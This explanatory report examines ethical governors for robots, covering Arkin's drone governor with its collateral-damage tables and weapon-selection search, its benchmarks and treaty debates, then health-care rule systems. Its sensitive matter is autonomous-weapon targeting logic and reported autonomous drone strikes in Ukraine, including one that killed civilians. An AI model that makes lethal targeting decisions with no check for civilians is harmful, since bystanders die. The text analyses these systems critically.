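An obligation can conflict with a prohibition, for instance when an enemy convoy has stopped beside a museum. The governor tests prohibitions before it considers the convoy's importance, and stops if one applies, so the prohibition always takes precedence. Arkin's group calls the prohibitions "inviolable" for this reason.

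When a prohibition blocks an attack, the interpreter sends a suppression message to the lethality permitter, the component between the controller and the weapons. The permitter replaces the attack with a non-lethal action, which in the prototype is just continuing the mission. The governor also sends the planning software the constraint that blocked the attack.

In step 3, if a target has surrendered or is wounded, the governor reclassifies him as a non-combatant and notifies friendly forces to take him prisoner. Arkin illustrates the need for this with a transcript from an Apache helicopter. A speaker believed to be the pilot reports that a man near a truck is wounded, and a second speaker orders him to hit the man anyway. The governor should refuse such an order if its blackboard contains the statement that the man is wounded. But recognising wounds and surrender was still an open research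 problem, so a robot might not be able to supply that statement.

The 2009 version of the algorithm had a gap between steps 5 and 6. It required the drone to optimise proportionality and then attack, but did not specify what to do if the search for a proportionate attack failed, although the separate search procedure could report a failure. Arkin and colleagues later added an explicit instruction not to engage if the robot cannot achieve proportionality.

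### The search over weapons and release positions

The search in step 5 is meant to apply the philosopher Michael Walzer's principle of double intention. The medieval principle of double effect excuses the foreseen death of innocent people in an attack if the attacker did not intend it and the harm is proportionate. In *Just and Unjust Wars*, Walzer argued that this is too permissive, and that the attacker must also try to reduce civilian casualties and make some sacrifice to do so.

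To estimate damage, the prototype draws three circles around the point of impact, one each for harm to combatants, harm to non-combatants and damage to buildings. It then uses what it knows about the surroundings to estimate casualties and structural damage. The group gave each weapon a set of made-up figures. These are the ones for an attack on a convoy of two to four vehicles:

| Weapon | Effectiveness | Radius for combatants | Radius for non-combatants | Radius for buildings |
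|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain gun | 2% | 0.5 ft | 1 ft | 0.5 ft |
| Hellfire missile | 20% | 10 ft | 20 ft | 10 ft |
| GBU-12 guided bomb | 90% | 1,000 ft | 2,000 ft | 500 ft |

The radius for non-combatants is always twice the radius for combatants. A blast harms soldiers and civilians alike, so the larger radius is a safety margin. For example, the governor counts a bystander 1,500 feet from the bomb as a possible casualty but treats an enemy soldier at the same distance as out of reach.

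The search starts with the most effective weapon for the target and setting. It goes through the release positions from which that weapon would neutralise the target, rejects any that would break a prohibition, and selects the remaining position with the least estimated damage. If firing from that position would still do too much damage, or if no positions remain, the search moves on to the next most effective weapon. If it runs out of weapons, it reports failure and the governor suppresses the attack.

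The procedure can be written compactly. Let D(w, x) be the estimated damage from releasing weapon w at position x, and let L(n) be the most damage the governor allows for a target at necessity level n. For each weapon, the search finds the permitted position x*(w) that minimises D(w, x). It then chooses the first weapon, in descending order of effectiveness, for which

D(w, x*(w)) ≤ L(n).

The governor therefore minimises damage only across the positions for a single weapon. Once the bomb has passed, the governor stops searching, even if a missile would have done less harm. This is weaker than Walzer's principle, because the drone gives up effectiveness only when it must do so to stay within the limit.

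The limit comes from a table that sets five levels of military necessity against four levels of collateral damage, meaning unintended harm to civilians and their property. The damage levels are none, low, medium and high, and each level of necessity permits damage up to a maximum:

| Military necessity | Most collateral damage allowed |
|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | None |
| 2 | Low |
| 3 | Medium |
| 4 | Medium |
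| 5 (highest) | High |

Levels 3 and 4 have the same limit, so raising a target from 3 to 4 does not change how much damage is allowed. Raising it from 4 to 5 matters far more, because at level 5 the table allows every category of damage, including "high", which has no upper bound. Only the prohibitions and the search for the least harmful position then protect civilians.

*How Does a Terminator Know When to Not Terminate?* (Anderson, 2010) gives a senior al-Qaeda operative as an example of a target critical enough to relax the limits. Someone has to rate the target, whoever fills in the table has to decide how much civilian harm each rating can justify, and someone has to decide how many deaths count as "low". The governor applies these decisions consistently, which is useful, but it can't check whether they were reasonable.

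### Enemy soldiers at a funeral

In the first scenario, set at a funeral, the drone flies a fixed route with orders to attack soldiers, small convoys and tanks inside two kill zones. No high-priority targets are known to be in the area, so the group set military necessity at level 2. The cemetery lies in the first kill zone, and the controller proposes attacking the soldiers there.

The evidence generator posts four statements about the target: it is identified, it is a muster of soldiers, it is inside the kill zone and it is close to a cultural landmark. The interpreter tests these statements against the active prohibitions. The rule against attacks outside the mission boundaries doesn't apply, because the soldiers are inside the kill zone. The rule about cultural landmarks does apply, so the governor suppresses the attack without testing any obligations or weapons.

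The rule protects the soldiers because they are in a cemetery, not because they are holding a funeral. It would not protect them if they were burying their dead in an open field, but it would protect soldiers who were launching an attack from the cemetery. Protecting mourners wherever they are would require another rule and a way for the drone to recognise a burial.

Arkin links this scenario to a real decision by US forces in Afghanistan in July 2006. According to CBS News' *U.S. To Probe Leaked Photo Of Taliban*, the military considered bombing more than 100 Taliban fighters but decided against it after determining that they were in a cemetery. It said observers had watched the group "over a significant period of time" and concluded that it was probably holding a funeral for insurgents killed earlier that day. In the simulation, the governor receives as input the information that those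 observers took a long time to establish.

The real case also raises the question of which memory should hold the rule. NBC News reported that rules of engagement had prevented the attack, while the prototype attributes its prohibition to the laws of war. If the ban came only from that mission's rules of engagement, it belongs in short-term memory, and commanders could omit it from the next mission. If it is a law of war, it stays in long-term memory, protected by the two-key safeguard. CBS News also quotes defence officials who did not promise that such sites could always be avoided, so the military kept more discretion for itself than the prototype allows the drone.

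### A convoy beside a hospital, an apartment building and a taxi

In the second scenario, the drone finds an enemy convoy in the second kill zone. A hospital stands a short distance to the west, a heavily populated apartment building to the north, and a stationary taxi to the south. The drone carries four Hellfire missiles and two GBU-12 bombs. Its controller again proposes an attack.

This time no prohibition blocks the proposal at step 3, even though the hospital is close to the convoy. The hospital is not the target, and its protection takes effect only when the governor considers where a weapon would land. A museum at the same distance might have stopped the attack at once, because the rule about cultural landmarks applies to any target near one. It seems odd that a museum gets wider protection than a hospital, but this probably reflects how the group wrote the two rules more than any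 view about their importance.

The interpreter then finds that the obligation to engage enemy convoys applies, and the search begins with the bomb. The governor rejects release positions that would damage the hospital because they violate the laws of war. It also rejects those that would damage the apartment building. No prohibition covers that building, but the damage would exceed the limit for a target at level 2.

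The search eventually finds a position that spares both buildings. The weapon figures count enemies within 1,000 feet of the bomb as casualties, so the governor can move the point of impact off the convoy and away from the buildings. No position removes all risk to civilians, and the chosen one may kill the people in the taxi. The governor classes this as low damage, which the table permits at level 2, so the drone may fire.

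The governor protects the civilians in this scenario to very different degrees. The hospital is safe from deliberate attack and from foreseeable blast damage at every level of necessity. The apartment building is safe only while the target's rating is low enough. At level 5, the governor could accept its destruction if it couldn't find a less harmful position for the bomb. Only that search for a less harmful position protects the taxi's occupants, and it doesn't save them in this case.

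At level 1, the table permits only attacks with no collateral damage, and every position for the bomb puts someone at risk, so the governor would refuse the attack with the bomb. The algorithm would next try the Hellfire. If a missile could hit the convoy with the taxi outside the missile's 20-foot radius, the governor could permit that attack. Otherwise it would try any remaining weapon and, if none passed, hold fire.

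The drone may therefore treat the taxi's occupants better when the target matters less, even if a missile is available in both cases. At level 2 the governor accepts the bomb without comparing it with the missile. On the prototype's figures, the bomb has a 90% chance of succeeding and a single Hellfire 20%. If the four missiles' chances were independent, firing all of them would succeed with probability 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 59%. A commander who took double intention seriously might well accept 59% to spare the people in the taxi. Others would think the convoy too dangerous to risk its escape, but the algorithm does not offer anyone the choice.

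The search also doesn't include waiting. The convoy might soon drive clear of the taxi, and a human crew with enough fuel could follow it until then. The governor rechecks the situation in each cycle, but it permits the attack as soon as one option is acceptable. Adding delay as an option would be fairly simple and an improvement, although the software would then have to predict where the convoy was going and whether the drone might lose it.

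### What the simulations did not test

The two scenarios show that the parts of the governor work together. The software blocked one attack for the intended reason and changed another to avoid two buildings, and a person can trace each decision to a constraint or a cell in a table. That is a reasonable result for a feasibility study, but it doesn't indicate how often the governor would be right in war.

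One reason is that both the weapon figures and the damage limits are hypothetical, as the group says. Changing them can reverse a decision. In the convoy example, the governor would have refused the bomb if the limit at level 2 had been different. The simulations therefore show that the governor applies a limit, but not whether the limit is lawful or the predicted damage realistic.

The prototype also relied on targets being identified correctly. Anderson describes a case from August 2007 in which a US drone crew in Nevada agreed that four men on an Afghan hilltop were insurgents and began preparing to launch a missile. Their commander noticed two of the men doing sit-ups and push-ups, which he had never seen the Taliban do, and further checks showed that the men were American soldiers. A governor's rules about landmarks and blast radii would not have saved them if it had received the crew's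 identification as true.

Arkin's group did not measure an error rate either. That would require a large set of test cases for which military lawyers had already decided the right answer. Researchers could then count missed violations and false alarms separately, since a governor that blocked everything would miss no violations. If a governor makes no errors in n independent trials, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Showing that it misses fewer than one violation in a thousand would therefore take about 3,000 cases that should be blocked, with no misses.

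Arkin was open about most of these limits. He told Anderson that the governor was too rudimentary even to prototype for field testing, and that a working version was at least a decade away. In 2014, his list of open research questions still included how to assess military necessity in the field, how to benchmark ethical agents, and how to optimise proportionality, although the prototype already had an algorithm for the last of these.

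More recently, Arkin and colleagues have tried to supply the missing measurements. With funding from the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), they have reused the convoy scenario as a test case for autonomous weapons in general. They propose to generate many variants of it in simulation and score how a weapon behaves in each. The final rating would combine these scores with the ethical difficulty of the mission and an assessment of the weapon's design. For legal compliance, 0 means the proposed use is illegal, 1 means it meets the minimum as a military lawyer defines it, and higher numbers mean it exceeds that minimum. A weapon can also earn a letter for going beyond the law, such as an A for double intention. The paper describes the method but does not yet rate any weapon.

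## Has any armed force fielded such a governor?

No armed force is publicly known to have fielded a governor that checks attacks against the laws of war. Armed forces rarely publish the software in their weapons, so one could exist in secret. But the known projects have produced simulations, proposals and test methods, and accounts of autonomous weapons in combat describe much simpler controls.

One such control limits where or when a weapon may attack. Another requires a human to approve each target. Neither requires the weapon to be programmed with rules about civilians or protected places. In Arkin's funeral scenario, the enemy soldiers are inside the kill zone, so a drone with only an area limit would attack them. A human operator would prevent the attack if he noticed the cemetery and knew that attacks there were prohibited. The governor prevented it because it had both the map data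 and the rule against attacking cemeteries.

A weapon can combine all of these safeguards, and Arkin's prototype treats the edge of the kill zone as one more prohibition. An army that says its drones have "safeguards" may therefore mean a governor or just a geographic limit on where they can attack.

### Arkin's prototype after 2009

In *Ethical Robots*, an article in Communications of the ACM, Arkin described how the Pentagon responded to his work. The Army had granted him $300,000 over three years, far less than any of his earlier defence grants, and he suggested that the amount might reflect how enthusiastic the department was about the subject. Asked whether the military intended to use the design, he said that a researcher finishes the project, hands it in and gets "little or no feedback". Officials kept talking to him, which he thought might mean they wanted more research.

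The prototype had run only in simulation and was not ready to field, so the lack of feedback doesn't show that the Pentagon rejected the idea.

### Protected symbols and naval missions

In 2018 Jason Scholz, an Australian defence scientist, and Jai Galliott, a military ethicist, proposed a much smaller module, which they called "minimally just AI". A person still orders the attack, but the weapon can recognise a few things it must not hit, such as a red cross emblem or people who are surrendering. If it recognises one, it does not carry out the attack. The module doesn't have to assess military necessity or proportionality, which were the hardest parts of Arkin's design.

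One advantage of this proposal is that if the module fails to detect a red cross, the people under it are no worse off than they would be with an ordinary missile, because a human has already ordered the strike. That stops being true if commanders start ordering riskier attacks because they trust the module to catch their mistakes. The module would also do nothing for most civilians, including the people in Arkin's taxi, because they carry no emblem.

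An enemy could also paint red crosses on its ammunition depots. The laws of war forbid this, but the weapon would still turn away from the depots. An army would therefore want a way to override the module, and a commander could misuse it to attack a real hospital. Minimally just AI remains a proposal, and no armed force is known to have fitted it to a weapon. A useful first test would measure how often a missile's camera recognises an emblem through smoke or at a steep angle.

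Researchers at the US Naval Postgraduate School started from mission planning for unmanned vessels. Their framework describes a mission as a series of goals, with conditions for moving from one to the next and constraints on what the vessel may do. Officers can read the plan, and software can check it for errors before launch. The researchers have simulated example missions, including a search for a sailor who fell overboard.

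Checking a plan before launch catches different mistakes from checking each action. It can reveal that a mission would let the vessel fire before anyone has given permission, but not that a fishing boat will sail into the area an hour later. To protect the boat, the plan needs a constraint that covers it, and the vessel needs software that recognises the boat and enforces the constraint at sea, which would give the vessel something close to a governor.

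### ASIMOV, a programme to measure ethical performance

The largest recent US effort in this field is DARPA's *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) Program* (2024), which invited proposals in January 2024 for ways to measure how ethically difficult a military task is and how ready an autonomous weapon is to perform it. The programme doesn't build governors, and DARPA (2024) stated that the programme was not building weapons or designing algorithms for them. Its manager, T. J. Klausutis, said, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible".

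DARPA awarded seven contracts, to CoVar, Kitware, Lockheed Martin, RTX Technology Research Center, Saab, Systems & Technology Research, and the University of New South Wales. CoVar's was worth $8 million, according to *Military takes on question of when AI is the right thing* (Military & Aerospace Electronics). Arizona State University shares the New South Wales contract (*ASU researchers awarded DARPA contract to develop framework for measuring ethical readiness*, Arizona State University, 2025). Arkin developed his scoring method for autonomous weapons with colleagues at Penn State and Lockheed Martin.

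The most complete published test comes from a team that includes Kitware. *REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that runs a weapon's software through many simulated missions. The paper acknowledges DARPA funding without naming ASIMOV, but it has the same aim and also reports "readiness levels". The team broke five principles from US defence policy, such as reliability and traceability, into 135 things that a simulator can record. One might be whether a drone detected a particular vehicle.

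Each recorded item has a difficulty from 0 to 100 based on the conditions, which in the paper's example of spotting vehicles from the air are rain, fog, altitude and time of day. The benchmark rates each condition separately and uses the lowest rating, so a flight through thick fog counts as easy if there is no rain. This is deliberately cautious, because a drone that passes gets credit only for the easiest condition it faced. But the difficulty score covers only how hard it is to see, not how hard it is to decide whether a convoy is worth the lives of people in a taxi.

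The drone's score in a run is the lowest difficulty among the items it passed, leaving aside a small adjustment for partial credit. A separate "confidence" figure gives the share of items it passed. The paper works through an example with three items of difficulty 30, 80 and 50:

| Run | Item at 30 | Item at 80 | Item at 50 | Score | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Passed | Passed | Passed | 30 | 100% |
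| Second | Failed | Passed | Passed | 50 | 67% |
| Average | | | | 40 | 83% |

The drone did worse in the second run but got a higher score, because failing the easiest item removed that item from the calculation. If it had passed everything twice, its average score would have been 30. The failure shows up as a drop in confidence, so a commander has to read both the score and the confidence, since anyone who ranked drones by score alone could choose the worse one.

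Diller and colleagues tried the benchmark on a simulated quadrotor drone that searched an area for military equipment, such as a mobile radar. They ran 215 set-ups, varying the drone's direction of approach, how well the target was concealed, and the number and proximity of civilians. The drone was good at finding objects and at classifying bystanders and enemies, and it usually completed its mission. But it often marked targets close to civilians, even in easy conditions. The team concluded that nobody should deploy it where bystanders were likely.

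This result is encouraging for advocates of governors because the drone could generally recognise the bystanders, but its software didn't act on that information. A rule against marking any target within a set distance of a civilian would address that fault, using evidence the drone already had. The team did not test such a rule. Running the same 215 set-ups with and without a governor would show how many dangerous markings the governor prevented and how many acceptable ones it blocked.

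The two scoring methods' "readiness levels" also aren't comparable, because Arkin and colleagues tie their scores to a legal minimum and the REBAR scale doesn't. *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* (2025) proposes something closer to a decision procedure, in which a weapon simulates its options, derives weights for attributes such as proportionality and the protection of its own forces, and decides whether to fire. Its test case is synthetic. Unlike Arkin's prohibitions, these weights would let a large enough gain on one attribute offset a loss on another.

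Keller reports in *COVAR to explore ethical use of artificial intelligence (AI) and machine autonomy* that ASIMOV was planned as a two-phase, 24-month programme. Contractors were at work by late 2024, so on that schedule it would end around the close of 2026. DARPA's *ASIMOV* page sets out aims but no results, and the agency has not announced a finished benchmark that military testers must use.

### Autonomous strikes in Ukraine

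Drones have begun to attack without a human approving the particular target. *AI Is Killing Autonomously* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026), which argues for a treaty, describes two cases. In the first, about two years earlier, a swarm of ten Ukrainian drones struck a field near Bakhmut and killed at least two soldiers. It was probably the first time that fully autonomous drones had killed people. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, said AI had identified the targets. He said of the selected area, "we know everything will be dead".

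The only onboard constraint in this account is the area. If Kokhanovskyy's description is accurate, the drones had no rule to spare a medic or a soldier trying to surrender. The lawfulness of the attack would then have depended on whether the people who chose the field were right about who was in it, and whether that was still true when the drones arrived.

In the second case, in July 2026, a Russian drone with experimental AI killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia. Its operators had programmed it to destroy propane tanks at a petrol station. Forensic analysis showed that it flew without a link to an operator and steered itself using a commercially available Nvidia chip. It failed to clear a building and exploded near sheltering people. Castellanos-Jankiewicz writes that the operators "selected a target category, not a victim", which is more precise than saying that the AI chose the target,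 as accounts of the strike sometimes do.

A governor might not have saved these people. If the drone hit a building on its way to the tanks, a check on the decision to attack would have come too late, and better obstacle avoidance would have helped more. A governor with a damage limit might have refused the mission earlier, because exploding propane tanks endanger anyone nearby. But the same army that chose the petrol station as its target would have had to install that limit.

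Neither account describes any onboard check for civilians, surrender or expected damage. This is only weak evidence that there was none, since drone makers and armies have good reasons to keep such details secret. In ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), activists said that armies had in a few instances used drones able to strike independently, but had not deployed them widely.

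Both cases matter for Arkin's argument because once jamming cuts the radio link, an operator can't approve a target or call off an attack, but an onboard governor can keep applying the rules it was given before launch. Applying those rules takes little computing power, but recognising a civilian from a small, fast and cheap drone is much harder.

### Would current rules require a governor, or accept one?

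None of the main rules or proposals requires a governor. The 2023 version of the US policy on autonomous weapons, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a person to approve each target. It also requires a weapon to complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intended, and otherwise to stop or request further instructions. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding.

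A developer can meet the requirement on time and area with a clock and a map. The directive leaves compliance with the laws of war mainly to the people who authorise and operate the weapon. It does not exclude a governor, and a developer could offer one to the reviewers as evidence that the weapon will behave as intended. The reviewers would still need to know how often the governor fails, which ASIMOV was meant to help measure.

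Which weapons need that review depends on what counts as autonomous, and Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, notes that nobody can agree on a definition. The question is becoming more urgent because Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that officials are already working to a timetable for it.

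The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, wants much tighter limits. In August 2026 it recommended a treaty that would prohibit autonomous weapons designed or used to target people directly (ICRC, 2026). Other autonomous weapons could attack only "military objectives by nature", meaning objects such as tanks that are military in themselves. A bridge or a petrol station can become a lawful target because of how an army uses it, but the treaty would require a person to decide to attack it.

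These limits would rule out Arkin's drone in the funeral scenario, however good its governor, because its orders are to attack groups of soldiers. They would also have ruled out the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia as a target. They would still allow a drone that attacked only tanks, and a governor could help keep it to those targets.

In its comments on a draft from the United Nations talks, the ICRC (2026) also supports requirements that an autonomous weapon be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. A governor would help meet some of these requirements, since it can record which constraint blocked an attack. It would help less with the earlier step, in which a neural network classifies a shape as a tank, because a log entry such as "TargetDiscriminated: true" doesn't explain why the network classified it that way.

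Those talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which 128 countries have joined and which works by consensus. Its expert group spent three years on a text about autonomous weapons. Under the December 2025 draft, the CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), states are not to make or acquire weapons that cannot be used in compliance with the laws of war. A state could cite a governor as part of its case that a weapon meets this test, but the test is about use and doesn't require any particular component.

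The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript. The report affirms the need for human control, but campaigners complained that it did not go far enough on weapons designed to strike people, according to World Radio Switzerland's *New global accord close to being finalised*. States disagree about what human control involves. In another United Nations transcript, Turkey insists that the text should not be read as requiring constant direct human control. On that reading, rules that people write before launch and a governor enforces in flight could count towards the required control.

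Castellanos-Jankiewicz thinks the report fails in this situation. Once a drone is jammed, only what people did before launch can count as human control, and they may never have seen the object it attacks. A governor would let them do more before launch, by specifying what the drone must not attack as well as what it should look for. It would not answer his objection about responsibility, because nobody would have verified the actual target.

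The convention's review conference in November 2026 could have opened negotiations on a binding treaty. Løvold (2026) recounts in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that a clear majority initially backed a plan to negotiate a protocol by 2028. Russia rejected the word "negotiate", and the majority gave way in stages over the last night. By 3:30 a.m., "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and a reference to "prohibitions and restrictions" had disappeared.

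The countries agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028, but did not settle whether it would be binding. Any one of them can still block it. For now, the convention does not require autonomous weapons to have a governor, though the existing laws of war still bind states whichever weapons they use.

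## How does a governor work in health care?

A health-care governor can keep the basic design of Arkin's weapons governor, which turns sensor data into true-or-false statements and tests rules against them, but its designers have to replace most of the rest. No treaty sets out how a robot should respond to a frustrated patient, so the rules have to come from clinical manuals, interviews or the designers' own judgement. A yes-or-no answer is also rarely enough, because the robot usually has to choose among several things it could say or do, and doing nothing can be the wrong choice.

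### A robot that mediates between patient and carer

People with Parkinson's disease often lose control of their facial muscles, which leaves them with a blank expression. Pettinati and Arkin (2018) report that even experienced carers judge these patients to be more depressed, less outgoing and less mentally able than patients without the condition (*A Robot to Provide Support in Stigmatizing Patient-Caregiver Relationships*). In 2015, Shim and Arkin adapted the weapons governor for a robot that sits with the patient and carer and steps in when someone's dignity is at risk (*An Intervening Ethical Governor for a Robot Mediator in Patient-Caregiver Relationships*).

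Dennis and Fisher point out that this governor monitors the two people, whereas Arkin's original monitored a machine. Its prohibitions and obligations apply mainly to the patient, who must not yell and must stay until the session ends. When a rule fires, the robot speaks or gestures, and no other component checks that response first. The system is therefore a governor more because it derives from Arkin's design than because of what it does, since a governor normally checks what its own robot is about to do.

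Arkin and colleagues had expected health care to suit a richer logic than weapons did, but Shim and Arkin used plain if-then rules. There are six:

| Rule | When it fires | What the robot may say |
|---|---|---|
| No yelling | The patient's voice stays well above its usual volume for a set time | "Let's calm down now." |
| No foul language | The patient's offensive words pass a set number | The same |
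| No interrupting | The patient talks over the carer, except for remarks like "uh-huh" | The same |
| No withdrawal | The patient stays quiet for longer than a set time | "You are not speaking a lot today. Do you feel bad?" |
| Stay in the session | The seat sensor detects nobody for longer than a set time | A request to come back |
| Safety first | The situation matches a known risk to the patient or carer | "I think it's not safe. Let's stop it now." |

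Each rule is stored in nearly the same format as a constraint in the weapons governor, with an added field for the response. To detect yelling, the robot measures the patient's average volume α in the first few minutes of a session. The rule fires if the volume then stays above α + τ for long enough, where τ is a margin that the researchers planned to set by experiment. Using each patient's own baseline allows for people who are naturally loud, but a patient who arrives angry will raise the baseline, and the robot may then miss the yelling.

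If several rules apply at once, the governor ranks them based on expert advice, with safety at the top. It takes one spoken line from the highest-ranked rule and can add gestures from the others, as long as they don't need the same motors. For example, a patient who swears in a dangerous situation would hear the safety warning and might also see a calming gesture. The governor records the responses it has tried, and if the same violation keeps recurring, it stops using those that haven't worked.

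Arkin told Weng that the rules came from occupational therapy guides. Some of the material on building rapport did, but the rules about anger cite a manual on outpatient treatment for substance abuse, along with general advice on angry patients. The manual recommends telling angry patients which behaviours are not allowed and what will happen if they continue. This is harsh treatment for someone with Parkinson's who has raised his voice because he can't open a pill bottle. An occupational therapy expert who reviewed the rules asked for changes so that the robot would not blame patients, and Shim and Arkin revised them.

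A bigger problem is that five of the six rules apply only to the patient. A carer who shouts or interrupts triggers nothing unless the situation counts as a safety risk, even though the project began with carers who misread their patients. The rule about withdrawal could even lead the robot to repeat their mistake. Parkinson's often weakens the voice, and the robot could mistake a faint voice for reluctance, much as a carer might mistake a blank face for boredom.

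### What older adults thought of the mediator

By 2017 the group had built the governor into a humanoid robot. According to Winfield, Michael and colleagues, in *Machine Ethics*, the robot could sense how loudly the patient spoke, when the patient stood up to leave, and when the adviser asked the patient to take a medicine. The group tested it in four scenarios: yelling, silence, leaving the room and safety. In the safety scenario, the robot might warn the adviser that the patient had a recorded bad reaction to the medicine. The rules about foul language and interrupting had no scenarios of their own.

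According to Shim's project page, *Intervening Ethical Governor*, the group evaluated these responses by recording simulated interventions, showing the videos to people aged 60 or over, and interviewing them about whether the robot had acted appropriately.

Torres (2017), in *Could your next doctor's appointment be mediated by a robot?*, reports that the nine older adults who took part had mixed views. They liked the safety interventions but disliked the robot's commanding and critical tone. One said that if the robot told him or her to calm down, "I'd smack him." They also worried about privacy and asked whether both patient and carer would have agreed to the robot's presence. None wanted it to have the authority to judge patients or make them feel blamed.

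The robot's line was already gentler by then. Torres quotes it as "I understand. Let's calm down a little bit!" The softer wording was evidently not enough, possibly because the safety warning tells people something they may not know, while the remark about yelling corrects an adult for something he knows he is doing. If so, the designers would do better to limit the robot to useful information than to keep rewording its reprimands.

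Nine interviews can reveal objections but are too few to show how common they are. The participants were also watching somebody else's conversation, and Arkin told Weng in February 2017 that the group had not yet tested the system with Parkinson's patients. The study therefore doesn't show whether the robot would improve a real relationship or how often it would intervene at the wrong moment. Winfield and colleagues consider this and four other early demonstrations of ethical robots far from practical use.

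Pettinati and Arkin's 2018 model corrects the one-sided monitoring by having the robot attend to both the carer and the patient. The robot encourages empathy when the carer looks away or raises her voice, and tries to lift the patient's mood when he withdraws. If the relationship is going well, it doesn't intervene. The researchers planned to have people label problems in recorded conversations, then check that software could recognise the same problems before a robot acted on them. That order is sensible, because a robot that can't read a patient's masked face shouldn't advise the carer. They were still setting up the study when they published.

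### Rules with "unless" clauses

De Sanctis and colleagues use their system, SLEEC@run.time, to govern the behaviour of a humanoid robot that helps people with diabetes follow an exercise programme and a diet. The robot counts repetitions with a camera, receives heart rate and glucose trends from the patient's smartwatch, reminds the patient about meals and can call a nurse.

Its rules are SLEEC rules, short for social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural. Townsend and colleagues introduced this format in 2022 as a way to turn broad principles, such as respect for autonomy, into instructions for a particular machine. Each rule has a default followed by exceptions:

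If C₀ then O₀, unless C₁, in which case O₁, unless C₂, in which case O₂.

Each C is a condition and each O an obligation. Every exception modifies the one before it, so the robot carries out obligation Oᵢ when

C₀ ∧ C₁ ∧ … ∧ Cᵢ ∧ ¬Cᵢ₊₁.

The software goes down the list until it meets a condition that is false, then carries out the obligation just before it. If every condition is true, it carries out the last obligation. Later clauses take priority over earlier ones, but the software reaches them only if all the earlier conditions are true. In everyday English, "unless the patient is hurt" would normally apply to any patient who is hurt, regardless of the earlier conditions.

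The difference matters in the exercise rule, which applies only during training time:

- If the patient is not exercising, show the next exercise after one minute.
- Unless the patient did too few repetitions, in which case encourage the patient.
- Unless the robot has already encouraged the patient, in which case ask on the screen how to continue.
- Unless the exercises have caused physical trouble, in which case announce that the session is suspended and alert the nurse.

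Suppose the programme asks for ten repetitions, and three patients have just stopped:

| Patient | Too few repetitions? | Already encouraged? | Physical trouble? | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A did all ten and is resting | No | No | No | Shows the next exercise after a minute |
| B stopped at six, despite encouragement, with a sore knee | Yes | Yes | Yes | Suspends the session and alerts the nurse |
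| C did all ten and has a sore knee | No | No | Yes | Shows the next exercise after a minute |

Patients B and C have the same injury, but the robot alerts the nurse only for B. C finished the set, so the software stops at the first exception and never reaches the clause about physical trouble. If a patient stops at six with a sore knee and has not yet been encouraged, the robot will encourage him. If he still doesn't continue, the robot should alert the nurse the next time it applies the rule. If he does continue, the rule no longer applies, because it covers only patients who are not exercising.

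De Sanctis and colleagues deliberately had the robot try encouragement first, so that it could tell a lack of motivation from a real physical problem without interrupting sessions unnecessarily. They also leave severe trouble to the robot's basic programming. But the last condition is true only if the robot already has evidence that the exercises have hurt the patient, and by then it has nothing left to find out by encouraging him.

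The mealtime rule has a similar flaw. By default, the robot reminds a patient who isn't ready to eat. There are exceptions for a patient who is asleep, in REM sleep, or at risk of hypoglycaemia (dangerously low blood sugar). Under the last exception, the robot alerts the nurse, but the software reaches it only if the patient is asleep and in REM sleep, when the robot would have informed the nurse anyway. If a patient is awake and at risk, the robot just reminds them to eat. Eating would probably help, but the nurse wouldn't know about the danger.

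Chains of exceptions work better when each exception depends on the one before. In another mealtime rule, the robot delivers the planned meal. If the patient asks for something outside the diet, the robot explains why the diet matters and still delivers the planned meal. But if the patient has trained well enough or is very distressed, it brings a different food that the diet allows. That last exception only makes sense if the patient has asked for other food. An emergency doesn't depend on anything earlier in the chain, so it needs a separate rule.

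Moving the nurse clause to the top of the exercise rule would not work, because the robot would then encourage only patients who were hurt. A designer could write a separate rule that alerts the nurse whenever an exercise causes trouble. The designer would also have to restrict the exercise rule to patients who are not hurt, because the software evaluates all the rules together and would otherwise still tell patient C to continue. De Sanctis and colleagues provide a check for such conflicts, in which the designer lists pairs of obligations that must never occur together, such as opening and closing the same door.

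### The monitor, the enforcer and the executor

SLEEC@run.time has three main components. In the evidential reasoning step, the monitor reads the robot's sensors and turns the readings into the conditions that the rules use. For instance, it treats a room at 26 °C or above as "too warm".

The enforcer passes the conditions to a program that runs the rules as an abstract state machine, a mathematical model in which if-then steps update stored values. The program returns any obligations that now apply. The executor translates these into tasks for the robot, and the robot's own software carries them out before its planned tasks. The robot switches tasks once it can do so safely.

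For patient B, the monitor reports that he has stopped early, has been encouraged and is in physical trouble. The enforcer gets back two obligations, to announce the suspension and to alert the nurse. The executor turns them into a spoken message for the patient and a call to the nurse.

Arkin's governor checks every attack that the drone proposes, and the drone never fires unless an obligation requires it to. The enforcer instead starts from the state of the patient and the room, and adds or replaces tasks when a rule requires it. It doesn't check each action the robot plans, so the robot follows its ordinary program when no rule applies. This default is reasonable in a rehabilitation centre, where a robot that did nothing without permission would leave people without their meals. But if the designers forget a rule, the enforcer won't protect the patient from the harm that rule would have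 prevented.

Keeping the rules in a separate model makes them easier to correct. Staff can upload a revised model while the robot is running, without changing the rest of its software. If a nurse noticed what happens to patient C, the developers could fix the rule this way.

### What the 750 test cases show

To test the enforcer, De Sanctis and colleagues generated 750 cases with random values for the conditions and derived the correct obligations for each case from the rules. A small wheeled robot stood in for the humanoid and supplied the made-up conditions, while the enforcement software ran on a separate computer connected by Wi-Fi. The software produced the correct obligations in all 750 cases.

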